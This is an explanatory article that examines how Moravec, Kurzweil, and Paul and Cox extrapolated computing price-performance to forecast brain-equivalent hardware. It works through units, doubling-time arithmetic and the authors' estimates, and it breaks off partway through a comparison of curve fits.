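# Forecasting computing power to mid-century: the projections of Moravec, Kurzweil, and Paul and Cox

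## How a trend in computing power becomes a forecast

The cost of computation has fallen for more than a century. Forecasts of computing power extend this trend to estimate when people will be able to afford a machine of a given speed. Between the 1970s and the 2000s, a handful of authors extrapolated the trend several decades ahead, using the human brain as a benchmark. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that cheap machines would have the power of one brain in the 2020s. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy the power of one brain by the early 2020s and of all human brains together by about 2050. Gregory Paul, an evolutionary biologist and dinosaur illustrator, and Earl Cox, an artificial intelligence consultant, made a broader claim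 in their book *Beyond Humanity* (1996). According to the publisher's press release, which Enigl passed on by e-mail in *Reverse Engineering of God* (1996), machine intelligence would probably replace human intelligence within the lifetime of many people then alive.

### What the units count

Forecasters usually compare machines from across a century by price-performance, the computation per second that a fixed sum of money buys, typically $1,000 in constant dollars. The sum they choose affects the predicted date. A $10 million supercomputer has 10,000 times the budget of a $1,000 desktop machine, so at equal price-performance it reaches any given speed about 13 doublings earlier. Moravec chose $1,000 deliberately. He thought nobody would use a supercomputer to do what a person can do, so humanlike machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

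Moravec measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is a single order to the processor, such as to add two numbers or move one of them, and a machine that executes 10 million instructions in two seconds rates 5 MIPS. The economist William Nordhaus, who rebuilt much of the historical data, considered MIPS a poor measure. In *The Progress of Computing* (2002), he objected that the definition doesn't specify how long the numbers are or what the instruction does with them, though a division takes far more work than an addition. He compared it to rating an engine by its revolutions per minute.

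Many published MIPS ratings measured a machine's speed relative to one minicomputer, Digital Equipment's VAX 11-780, which by convention was rated at exactly 1 MIPS. Testers ran a short program called Dhrystone on a newer machine and divided its score by the VAX's score of about 1,700. A machine fifty times as fast as the VAX on Dhrystone was rated at 50 MIPS, however many instructions it executed per second.

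Dhrystone dates from 1984, so it was no help with the machines of 1940. Moravec rated those with a formula, which Nordhaus reproduces:

power = 0.05 × [6 + log₂(memory) + word length] ÷ [(7 × add time + multiply time) ÷ 8]

Word length is the number of bits in each number the machine handles. The first bracket approximates the information that passes through the machine in one operation. The second is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. The factor of 0.05 scales the result so that the VAX again comes out at 1. For a machine with about a million bits of memory, doubling the word length from 16 to 32 bits raises the rating by about 38 per cent if speed stays the same.

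The formula ignores nearly everything a modern computer does besides arithmetic. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, therefore used different measures for different machines, from the speed of addition for early calculators to suites of demanding programs for recent computers. His unit is the speed of a person with a pencil, who needs seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. A century-long line of "computing power" thus joins measurements of different abilities. Kurzweil's chart, for example, goes back to the equipment of the 1890 US census, whose tabulator could only count punched cards.

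Modern AI hardware is rated in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where a floating-point operation is a piece of arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. An instruction that only moves data contains no such operation, while one instruction on a recent chip can perform many, so any conversion between MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and FLOP/s is rough. Grace (2015), of the forecasting project AI Impacts, treated 2.3 million MIPS as about a trillion FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) cites a fit by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in which FLOP/s rise only as MIPS to the power 0.89, so that a thousandfold rise in MIPS goes with a rise of about 470-fold in FLOP/s. A drifting exchange rate like this changes the slope of the trend line, while a constant error would only shift the whole line up or down.

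A FLOP/s figure also means little without the numerical precision, the number of bits the machine uses for each number. Fewer bits allow more operations per second on the same chip, so a jump in the headline figure may come partly from shorter numbers, which are useful only for programs that tolerate lower precision. Specialised hardware also makes speeds hard to compare. Moravec estimated that the chips in Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, worked through chess moves like a 3-million-MIPS computer, while the machine's general-purpose part managed a thousand MIPS.

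Kurzweil's unit, calculations per second (cps), is the loosest of those used in these forecasts because its meaning changes partway along his curve. His twentieth-century data are in instructions per second. From 2000 onward, the curve assumes the simple calculations of a neural network (a program made of many connected units, loosely modelled on neurons), which he estimates are at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. Kurzweil equates this factor of 100 with about six years of progress in price-performance. It would equal nearly seventeen years if price-performance doubled only every two and a half years.

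### Straight lines and bent ones

The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth, and growth with a constant doubling time is exponential. On an ordinary chart such growth hugs the floor for most of its length and then shoots up. Moravec and Kurzweil used a logarithmic scale instead, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples; each major division on Moravec's chart is a factor of a thousand. If S₀ is today's price-performance and T the doubling time in years, then after t years

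S = S₀ × 2^(t/T)

and the logarithm of S rises by the same amount every year, which makes the plot a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. An order of magnitude, a factor of ten, takes about 3.3 doublings.

Moravec and Kurzweil both found that the doubling time of computing power had shrunk. In *Power and Presence*, a chapter of his book *Robot*, Moravec (1998) plotted 150 computers from 1900 to 1997 and saw the doubling time fall from two years to one within three decades. Kurzweil plotted 49 machines and called the pattern double exponential growth, meaning that the rate of growth itself grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking.

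Steady and accelerating growth are hard to tell apart over a short period. Suppose that one quantity keeps doubling every two years, and that another starts at the same pace but has a growth rate that doubles every 20 years. After ten years, the steady quantity has doubled five times and the accelerating one six times. Ordinary scatter among computers of the same year could easily hide that factor-of-two difference. After forty years, the steady quantity has doubled 20 times, a millionfold increase, while the accelerating one has doubled 43 times, an increase of about ten trillion times.

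An upward bend can also be interpreted in more than one way. Nordhaus found a break in the trend around the Second World War, with slow progress before it and fast progress after. When the data are sparse, two straight segments that meet at a kink can look much like a smooth curve, but extending them gives different forecasts, because the curve keeps getting steeper while the kinked line continues at its last slope. More recently, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, an essay with data to 2023, defends Kurzweil's plot against analysts who find a doubling time of two to three years.

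### Transistors and the cost of computation

People often call all of these curves "Moore's law". Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, for example, uses the name for growth in available computing power. Strictly, the law is an observation about manufacturing. It describes the number of transistors, or tiny switches, on a chip, not how fast a computer runs or how much computation $1,000 buys. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years.

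Computing power per dollar can grow faster or slower than the number of transistors on a chip. Kurzweil argued that as long as smaller transistors also ran faster, twice as many of them at twice the speed gave four times the computing power. Designers increased it further, for instance by having a chip start one instruction before finishing the last, or by keeping frequently used data close to the processor. But a chip with twice the transistors at twice the price may provide no more computing power per dollar than the old one.

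Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated the falling cost of computation rather than the growth in transistor counts. Their charts begin with calculating machines built half a century before the integrated circuit. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and the cost to keep falling by other means, such as three-dimensional circuits. An end to transistor doubling would therefore not refute his forecast by itself, nor do rising transistor counts confirm it.

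### From the chart to a date

In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec estimated that the brain does the work of ten trillion operations per second and that machines improve a thousandfold every twenty years. He concluded that hardware should be powerful enough to match the brain in less than fifty years. Later forecasters follow the same steps. They fit a trend to past machines, choose a target, and find the year in which the extended trend reaches it.

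Fitting the trend requires judgement about which machines to include and how far back to start. Kurzweil describes his 49 as "famous" calculators and computers, and choosing famous machines may favour the best of their day. *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm, Calculations*, the source list for Kurzweil's chart, includes Moravec's table of processors, so agreement between their slopes is weaker support for the trend than agreement between two independent measurements would be. Nordhaus also started from Moravec's data, but he found some of it inaccurate and set about checking all of it against original sources.

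The target must be in the same unit as the trend, and it needs a price. Moravec's figure for the brain assumes very efficient programs on a general-purpose computer, so comparing it with a chart of low-precision FLOP/s requires a conversion. The figure is also a target only for hardware, which Kurzweil called "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human levels of ability.

What remains is arithmetic, provided the trend holds:

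years to target = T × log₂(target ÷ today's level)

In an invented example, the target is 100,000 times the computing power that $1,000 buys today. Reaching it takes 16.6 doublings, or about 17 years at one doubling a year, 25 years at one every eighteen months, and 42 years at one every two and a half years. A forecaster working in 2000 would therefore have predicted 2017, 2025 or 2042, depending only on the doubling time. The table also shows the effect of a target that is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

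| Target, as a multiple of today's level | Doublings needed | Years, if doubling takes 1 year | Years, if it takes 1.5 years | Years, if it takes 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 13 | 20 | 33 |
| 100,000 | 16.6 | 17 | 25 | 42 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 20 | 30 | 50 |

A tenfold error in the target moves the forecast date by three to eight years. The choice of doubling time moves it by 25 years in the middle row alone. At one doubling a year, the target would have to be wrong by a factor of about 30 million to move the date that far. This is because an error in the target adds or removes a fixed number of doublings, while an error in the doubling time changes the length of every remaining doubling.

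The choice of unit can shift the forecast date more than a tenfold error in the target would. AI Impacts reports that Sandberg and Bostrom found computation per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years when measured in MIPS, but every 7.7 years when measured in FLOP/s. At those rates, the hypothetical target is 28 years away using MIPS and more than 38 years away using FLOP/s.

Kurzweil wrote that estimates of the brain's computing power could be wrong by orders of magnitude and shift his dates by only a few years. In "The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited", the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he halved his figure for the brain and left the dates unchanged. That is fair if computing power doubles every year or faster, but the doubling time is itself in question. The same appendix gives a figure a thousand times higher for simulating the brain neuron by neuron. A factor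 of a thousand delays the forecast by ten years if computing power doubles every year, and by 25 years if each doubling takes two and a half years.

The gap between the two paces of doubling grows when the forecast extends to more distant milestones. Kurzweil goes from the computing power of one human brain to that of ten billion, which requires another 33 doublings. These would take 33 years at the faster pace and 83 at the slower.

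## Moravec: brain-equivalent hardware in cheap machines by the 2020s

Over about twenty-five years of work on his forecast, Moravec twice raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold. He put it at about 10¹² operations per second in the 1970s, at 10¹³ in his book *Mind Children* (1988), and at 10¹⁴, or 100 million MIPS, in the 1998 paper and in *Robot*. His date for a brain-equivalent $1,000 machine barely moved between the last two estimates, because by 1998 he also believed computers were improving twice as fast.

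### A million PDP-10s

As a student at Stanford in the 1970s, Moravec tried to make a vehicle find its way through clutter using a television camera. His program took several minutes to process each picture on the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, which ran at about 1 MIPS. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, argued instead that the machines were about a million times too slow, a figure he reached in two ways.

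Moravec based one estimate of the brain's computing power on vision. He estimated that the human visual system applies about 1,000 simple operations in succession, such as subtracting the local average brightness, to a picture of a million points ten times a second. That makes 10,000 picture-wide operations per second. A carefully coded program on a PDP-10 took 160 seconds to do one, so the machine was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. Moravec then reduced this factor by ten or so, on the grounds that a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. He concluded that vision alone would require about 100,000 PDP-10s.

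The other derivation covers the whole brain and comes from information theory. If a system can move to any of N equally likely next states, and each move takes a time t, then

compute power = log₂ N ÷ t

in bits per second. Moravec assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change once a millisecond. Such a brain has 2 to the power of 40 billion possible next states, so log₂ N is 40 billion and the compute power is 40 trillion bits per second. He rated the PDP-10 at 8.5 million on the same scale. The ratio is nearly five million, which he called "about a million". A million machines of 1 MIPS make 10¹² operations per second, the figure that Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gave when he looked back on this period.

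To estimate the price of a machine as powerful as the brain, Moravec listed past transistor prices, which had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950. He expected them to fall a hundredfold over the next five years, as manufacturers put microprocessors into stoves and cars, and then tenfold over the following five. A $1,000 computer of the time was nearly as powerful as a PDP-10, so a million of them, for a billion dollars, would roughly match the brain. In the late 1980s, after the thousandfold fall, the same power would cost $1 million. If prices had kept falling only tenfold every five years, it would have cost $10 million.

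In 2004 Moravec remembered the plan as an Apollo-scale effort costing a few billion dollars over ten years, which is roughly what a million processors would have cost without the thousandfold fall in price. By the end of the 1970s, he recalled, he no longer expected such a programme. He thought a supercomputer could have the necessary power in about twenty years if people put as much effort into it as the weapons laboratories put into theirs.

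### From the retina to the brain

For *Mind Children* he redid the calculation using the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, sets out the steps. The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports on one small patch of the image about ten times a second, signalling an edge, for instance, or a movement. Programs for robot vision could make the same kind of detection, and each one took at least 100 instructions. Hence:

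1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

Moravec's estimate for the retina, 1,000 MIPS, was about the speed of the Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the day. He based it on how many instructions a programmer needs to get the same output as the retina, so he didn't need to know how neurons compute. His instruction count stayed within a factor of a few. The PDP-10 had taken 160 microseconds per image point at roughly one instruction per microsecond, or about 160 instructions, and *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec 2000) gives a few hundred. If the retina does more with an image than find edges and movement, 1,000 MIPS is too low.

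The step from the retina to the whole brain is much less certain. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but takes up 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are smaller than average. Scaling by neurons gives 10¹² operations per second, and scaling by volume gives 10¹⁴. In the 1980s Moravec multiplied by 10,000, which he called a compromise, and got 10¹³. In 2004 he remembered having scaled by neuron count, but that would have given a tenth of his published figure.

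The chart in *After Life* showed the cost of computation falling a thousandfold every twenty years, or one doubling of price-performance every two years. Matching the brain would take a million times the power of a typical desk computer, so at that rate Moravec expected a brain-equivalent personal computer in forty years, or about 2029. A supercomputer needed only a 10,000-fold increase, which he expected to take "a little over twenty years", though at the same rate it would take nearly 27.

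*Mind Children* predicted that a supercomputer costing $10 million would match the brain's power before 2010, and that a personal computer costing $1,000 would do so by 2030, according to a passage that the programmer Hal Finney (1999) quoted in *Re: Hans Moravec*, a message to a mailing list. In 2004 Moravec recalled predicting a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. The two versions are compatible. If computing power per dollar grows a thousandfold every twenty years, a budget ten times as large brings the date forward by nearly seven years, so $1,000 by 2030 implies $10,000 by about 2023. The book's wording is still the better evidence of what he predicted in 1988. Its supercomputer date is only approximate, since working back from the $1,000 machine gives about 2003 and working forward from the Cray 2 gives about 2015.

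For the 1998 paper Moravec dropped the compromise and scaled by volume alone, multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 to get 100 million MIPS. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, which the journal published with comments from the economist Robin Hanson (1998) and others, Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina was a fair sample. It is flat, repetitive and highly optimised, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do more computing for its size. He would have scaled by neurons instead, which lowers the figure, yet he concluded that 100 million MIPS might be 10 to 100 times too small. Only his separate count of signals between groups of cortical neurons gave a higher figure, by a factor of 100.

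Moravec replied that evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two half the size, using the same material and energy. Selection should therefore favour the most computation per unit of volume, however many cells that takes. He conceded that his estimate from the retina might be wrong in either direction. Vision matters so much, and the retina has to be so thin, that its tissue may be unusually efficient, which would make his figure for the brain too high. The figure would be too low if evolution had found better designs where tissue didn't have to be transparent. He also rejected counting neural switching events, his own method in the 1970s, writing that what mattered was the final computation, "not the fuss in doing it".

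His measurements of the retina changed too. The 1998 paper describes it as less than a square centimetre in area and half a millimetre thick. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article for *Scientific American*, Moravec made it two centimetres across and counted only the tenth of a millimetre that processes the image. That circuitry weighs 0.02 grams, and the brain is 75,000 times heavier. Scaling up by that ratio gives 75 million MIPS, which he rounded up to the same 100 million. By 2000 he was calling the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

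One of Moravec's two checks on the total used Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The machine examined 200 million positions a second, and chess programs on ordinary computers averaged 16,000 instructions per position. Multiplying these figures gives about 3 million MIPS, which was his rating for Deep Blue and a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and he took the closeness of the chess match as support for his estimate.

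Nobody had measured that figure of one thirtieth. With a brain estimate of 10¹³ operations per second, the fraction would have been about a third, and with 10¹⁵ about a three-hundredth. Either might also have seemed plausible. The chess match is evidence only against brain estimates well below 3 million MIPS, and only if Kasparov's way of choosing a move takes as much computation as Deep Blue's.

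The other check compares memory with speed. Computers had long carried about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores one byte, then the brain holds 100 million megabytes, which matches the estimate of 100 million MIPS. But the figure of one byte per synapse was a guess. Moravec also pointed out that computers have this ratio because it suits their users, since a machine with one megabyte per MIPS runs through its whole memory in about a second. Security cameras and flight controllers have quite different ratios, so the match is weak evidence about brains.

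### 150 machines and three rates of growth

Moravec (1998) charts 150 machines in *Robot*. In the chart's caption, *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, he credits a 1994 computer architecture class at New York University with the data for 1987 to 1994. For recent machines, he converted scores from several benchmark suites, which are sets of programs that test memory as well as arithmetic, into MIPS. He told Sandberg that the suites usually agreed to within a factor of two.

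Moravec read the chart as showing that computing power for a given price rose a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940, doubling every four years, and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, doubling every two years. The doubling time then fell to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the 1990s. In 1989 he had described the same century of data as a "remarkably steady" thousandfold rise every twenty years, which would have made the rise from 1900 to 1940 a millionfold. Machines built after 1989 can explain why he revised the recent part of the curve, but not why he revised the early part.

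The evidence for the 12-month rate covers less than a decade. According to Moravec's summary of the chapter in *Robot*, personal computers provided 10 MIPS in 1993 and over 100 in 1997, a doubling about every 14 months. In the 1998 paper, the power available to individual AI programs rises from 1 MIPS in 1990 to 500 in 1998, a doubling every 11 months. Some of that gain may have come from using more expensive machines, since a low-end personal computer provided 1 MIPS in 1990 and, by his later account, 100 MIPS in the middle of the decade required an expensive workstation.

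His own figures are enough to redo the extrapolation. In 1990, 1 MIPS cost $1,000. In 1999, Apple's iBook laptop cost $1,600 and ran at more than 500 MIPS, or about 310 MIPS per $1,000. That year he also estimated that the typical personal computer was a million times less powerful than the brain, which implies 100 MIPS. The table shows when each extrapolation reaches 100 million MIPS, his estimate for the brain.

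| Starting point | Doublings needed | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS per $1,000 in 1990 | 26.6 | 2017 | 2030 | 2043 |
| 310 MIPS per $1,000 in 1999 | 18.3 | 2017 | 2026 | 2036 |
| 100 MIPS in a typical personal computer in 1999 | 19.9 | 2019 | 2029 | 2039 |

At the growth rate of the 1990s, cheap machines would reach the target shortly before 2020. They would reach it during the 2020s if the doubling time were roughly 14 to 18 months. The forecast therefore allows for some slowdown, but not a return to the two-year doubling time of 1940 to 1980. Moravec expected no slowdown. He thought components exploiting quantum interference would replace ordinary transistors and might speed up growth further, and that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

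Moravec's statements about the "present pace" are slightly inconsistent. A millionfold gap is 20 doublings, so it closes in 20 years at one doubling a year, and a small model he wrote for Hanson in 1998 gives the same figure. But in *Rise of the Robots* he wrote that closing the gap would take 30 or 40 years at the present pace, which implies doubling times of 18 or 24 months. In 2000 he estimated two or three decades. The longer spans seem to allow for slower growth, though he presented them as the current trend.

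The faster pace also explains why his $1,000 date stayed near 2030 while the target rose tenfold. A tenfold increase requires 3.3 more doublings, which at two years each would have delayed the date to about 2037. Moravec said in 2004 that the quicker fall in computing costs "fortunately" made up the difference.

### Programs and budgets

Dividing 100 million MIPS among the brain's 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec admitted that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. He had in mind efficient programs that would use about 1 MIPS to reproduce the function of a group of about a thousand neurons, without simulating each cell.

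The retina was the one case where programmers had done something like this. Moravec relied on the length of the genome to extend the retina example to the rest of the brain. A few billion bits cannot specify the connections of 100 billion neurons one by one, so he inferred that the brain consists largely of regular structures, which learning then shapes. That makes shortcuts plausible but doesn't show how much computation they save. Inefficient programs would also increase the computing power required. In the 1970s he estimated that running his vision routines in an interpreted version of Lisp, a programming language popular in AI, would take 10 to 100 times as many machines. At one doubling every 18 months, hardware would take ten years to improve by a factor of 100.

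He also assumed that AI advances at the rate at which researchers' computers get faster. He used this to answer the objection that computers had improved enormously since 1960 while AI had not. AI laboratories used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. All of these ran at around 1 MIPS. Moravec (1998) explains in *The big freeze*, another chart caption from *Robot*, that the number of AI computers rose as funding declined, which used up the whole gain in price-performance. By his conversion, the typical AI program for thirty years had less power than an insect's nervous system. The speed of a researcher's computer began to climb only after 1990, when its price stopped falling.

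As evidence, he pointed to what programs could do at each speed. At 1 MIPS a robot could follow a white line, at 10 MIPS a complicated grey patch, and at 100 MIPS a road. Programs for reading printed text became good at about 10 MIPS, using letter-shape detectors that programmers built by hand. At 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

Hanson had two objections. If progress depends on the power of the typical researcher's computer, a funder could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers, and he asked whether Moravec would endorse that. He also noted that Moravec's examples came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because the work needed so much computing. Those researchers had chosen problems they believed were limited by how much a program knew, and the examples did not show that faster machines would help with those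 problems.

Moravec answered the point about supercomputers partly from experience. A few AI laboratories had received a Connection Machine, a computer made of thousands of tiny processors. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of fitting his robot program onto one and never got more than about 40 MIPS, while his desktop workstation ran at 20. In his model, 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers achieve human-level AI in year 20. If the funder keeps 500 of them and doubles their computing power, the hardware is ready in year 19, and ten researchers with $10 million machines would have it in year 14. But he didn't think ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Hanson replied that the model doesn't include how many experiments the job needs, or how that number depends on the size of the workforce.

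Moravec conceded some points about the fields limited by knowledge. He agreed that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly received vast computing power, and that larger AI systems would need much more data gathering than anyone had yet attempted. He claimed that computing power set the pace "under current circumstances". This is much weaker than a law connecting MIPS to intelligence, and it leaves open what happens once MIPS are cheap.

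Much of the wait between 1998 and the 2020s comes from Moravec's assumption that nobody would use a supercomputer to imitate one person. The largest machines of 1998 already ran at a few million MIPS, and he expected their successors to have more than enough power for a brain a decade later. But those machines cost tens of millions of dollars. Cutting the price of the same computing power from $20 million to $1,000 takes 14 doublings in computing power per dollar, which is 14 years at the 1990s pace of one doubling a year, or 21 years at one every 18 months.

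In the same paper, Moravec made an exception for training. He imagined large computers at the factory, perhaps supercomputers with 1,000 times the power of anything that fits in a robot, working through large sets of examples and distilling the results into programs for "myriads" of robots. A manufacturer could spread the cost of such a computer over every robot sold, so his argument against spending $20 million on a single artificial person would not apply. He did not say when such a computer might become worth building.

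### Humanlike robots by 2040, and the disputed date of 2010

Moravec expected human-level machine intelligence to arrive later than the hardware. In *Rise of the Robots* he forecast a freely moving machine with the intellectual capabilities of a human being by 2040, at least ten years after the $1,000 computer. (The summary printed above the article gives 2050 as the date by which robot brains will start to rival human intelligence.) He expected simpler robots first, beginning by 2010 with general-purpose machines that had 5,000 MIPS and the abilities of a lizard. A mouselike generation with 100,000 MIPS would learn from reward and punishment, and a monkeylike one with 5 million MIPS would rehearse actions in simulation before trying them.

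Moravec's robots lag behind the chips partly because he expected each generation of robots to earn the money for the next. At the pace of the 1990s, laptops would have gone from 500 MIPS in 1999 to 5,000 MIPS by about 2003, a little more than three doublings. Moravec allowed until 2010 for a robot with that much computing power, which he thought would follow from the commercial success of simpler cleaning and delivery robots.

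Moravec's forecast for a working human-level robot slipped by about two years in the decade after *Mind Children*, from about 2038 to 2040. The book describes a robot that would work alongside people "in half a century", with reasoning far better than a human's and with perception and movement about as good. Finney thought Moravec had put off human-level AI by ten to thirty years, "not a very encouraging rate of progress", because he compared 2040 with the book's dates of 2010 and 2030, which are for computing power.

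The same sentence about the $10 million supercomputer led to another argument in 2021. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, said that Moravec had predicted human-level AI for 2010. The AI researcher Paul Christiano and the essayist Gwern Branwen disputed this. Christiano thought Yudkowsky had probably misread the sentence, which is about hardware and assumes that the rate of improvement continues into the 21st century. He inferred from the surrounding text that Moravec expected transformative effects from AI between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars. Yudkowsky granted that Moravec might have updated his argument between 1988 and 1998.

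Moravec's texts of the 1980s put humanlike machines after 2030 rather than in 2010, which is later than both Yudkowsky's and Christiano's readings. *After Life* dates the hardware and then describes the software developing through a slow sequence of robots. The first general-purpose models arrive around 2000, and machines that can simulate the world around them perhaps by 2020. By 2030 the robots are ready for human-level reasoning, which Moravec expected to come from a separate line of AI research, and he warned that combining the two "may take many years". He also notes in the article that supercomputers costing $10 million or more are "reserved for serious work", so even then he wasn't counting on one for AI.

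Moravec claimed that computing power sets the pace of AI, and a reader who takes that literally will treat a hardware date as a date for AI. This helps explain Yudkowsky's reading. Moravec himself came close to doing the same in the 1970s. His 1978 essay proposed a computer built from many linked processors to achieve human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade", meaning the 1980s. He had given up that forecast by the time he wrote *Mind Children*.

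## Kurzweil: growth that keeps speeding up, to all human brains for $1,000 by 2049

Kurzweil's forecast for mid-century depends on growth continuing to speed up, whereas Moravec's allowed for it to slow a little after the 1990s. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of ten billion brains, his round figure for the human race, around 2049. He expected one cent to buy the computing power of one brain around 2037 and of the whole human race around 2059. He calculated all four dates from one formula, which he fitted to the machines of the twentieth century.

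### The law and its five technologies

Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is a claim about evolution, which he takes to include technology as well as living things. Each stage produces better methods, which the next stage builds on, so progress speeds up exponentially. Engineers, for example, use today's computers to design tomorrow's. As the process becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it. Kurzweil argues that this extra investment turns exponential growth into double exponential growth.

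Much of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns concerns progress that has no standard unit of measurement. Kurzweil estimated that the overall pace of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) measured the pace by how long an invention took to reach a quarter of the US population. The telephone took 35 years and the World Wide Web took seven. But the Web could spread over telephone lines already in place, so part of the difference reflects earlier investment rather than faster invention.

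The evidence for computing is better. Kurzweil's chart of 49 machines plots instructions per second per $1,000, in constant dollars, across five hardware technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He calls each technology a "paradigm". Each one's growth follows an S-curve, starting slowly, rising steeply and then levelling off. Kurzweil claims that each time one technology levelled off, another took over and kept the overall growth going. Moore's law describes only the fifth paradigm, integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth.

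The claim rests on only four handovers in a century, and the one from relays to vacuum tubes fits it badly. In *Turing's Prophecy*, the text of a 1995 speech, Kurzweil (2001) describes two British codebreaking machines of the Second World War. Robinson, from 1940, used relays, and Colossus, from 1943, used vacuum tubes and was by his account 1,500 times as fast. Relays had not levelled off in those three years, but engineers working under wartime pressure had found something far better. On Kurzweil's later formula, price-performance would have only a little more than doubled in the same time. He doesn't give the machines' prices, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the smooth curve averages over some very large jumps.

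In 1995 Kurzweil told an audience that every calculator and computer since 1890 formed "an essentially straight line" on a logarithmic chart, with price-performance doubling every 18 months. By 2001 he described growth over the same century as speeding up, with a doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Over a century, doubling every 18 months multiplies price-performance by about 10²⁰, while the 2001 formula multiplies it by 10^14.4, nearly half a million times less.

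Kurzweil's data do at least bend upward. Ka-Ping Yee, a senior associate of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, redrew the chart from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for a lecture. In *progress in computational power*, Yee reports that the best fit curves slightly upward even on a logarithmic scale, and that a straight line doesn't work. Yee plotted the same machines as Kurzweil, so this confirms the shape of the plot but not Kurzweil's choice of machines.

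### The formula of 2001

Kurzweil's formula for the number of calculations per second (cps) that $1,000 buys is

cps per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 1900, the formula raises 3.4 to the power 0, which gives 1, so the exponent of 10 is 6 − 11 = −5. This means $1,000 buys one calculation every 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. For 2000, the formula raises 3.4 to the power 1, so the exponent of 10 is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4. By 2050 that exponent is 26.6.

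The doubling time follows from the slope of the exponent. Each year the exponent rises by about 6 × (ln 3.4 ÷ 100) × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100), or 0.0734 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100). A doubling raises it by log₁₀ 2, or 0.301. Dividing the second number by the first gives

doubling time in years = 4.1 ÷ 3.4^((year − 1900)/100)

| Year | cps per $1,000 | Doubling time in years | Human brains per $1,000, at 2 × 10¹⁶ cps each |
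|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5 | 4.1 | – |
| 1950 | 10^0.1 | 2.2 | – |
| 2000 | 10^9.4 | 1.2 | one eight-millionth |
| 2020 | 10^15.1 | 0.94 | one seventeenth |
| 2025 | 10^16.7 | 0.89 | 2.5 |
| 2050 | 10^26.6 | 0.65 | 20 billion |

The formula closely matches the doubling times Kurzweil gives for earlier decades. Under it, price-performance doubles every 2.8 years on average from 1910 to 1950 and every two years from 1950 to 1966. But it doesn't reach one doubling a year until 2015, whereas Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that this was already the current rate. The acceleration is gradual, with the doubling time halving every 57 years.

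Setting the formula equal to a target and solving for the year gives the date. One brain's capacity is 2 × 10¹⁶ cps, or 10^16.3. Adding 11 to the exponent and dividing by 6 gives 4.55, which is 3.4 to the power 1.238, so the date is 123.8 years after 1900, late in 2023. One cent is a hundred-thousandth of $1,000, so finding the date when a cent buys the same capacity means adding 5 to the target's exponent. The price of one brain's capacity falls from $1,000 to one cent in 14 years, from 2023 to 2037, but the price for all human brains falls that far in only ten, from 2049 to 2059, because the doubling time is shorter by then.

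### What depends on the bend

Three constants define the curve, and Kurzweil says only that the twentieth-century data match it. Other curves pass through the same two end points. One example is

cps per $1,000 = 10^(15 × 1.96^((year − 1900)/100) − 20)

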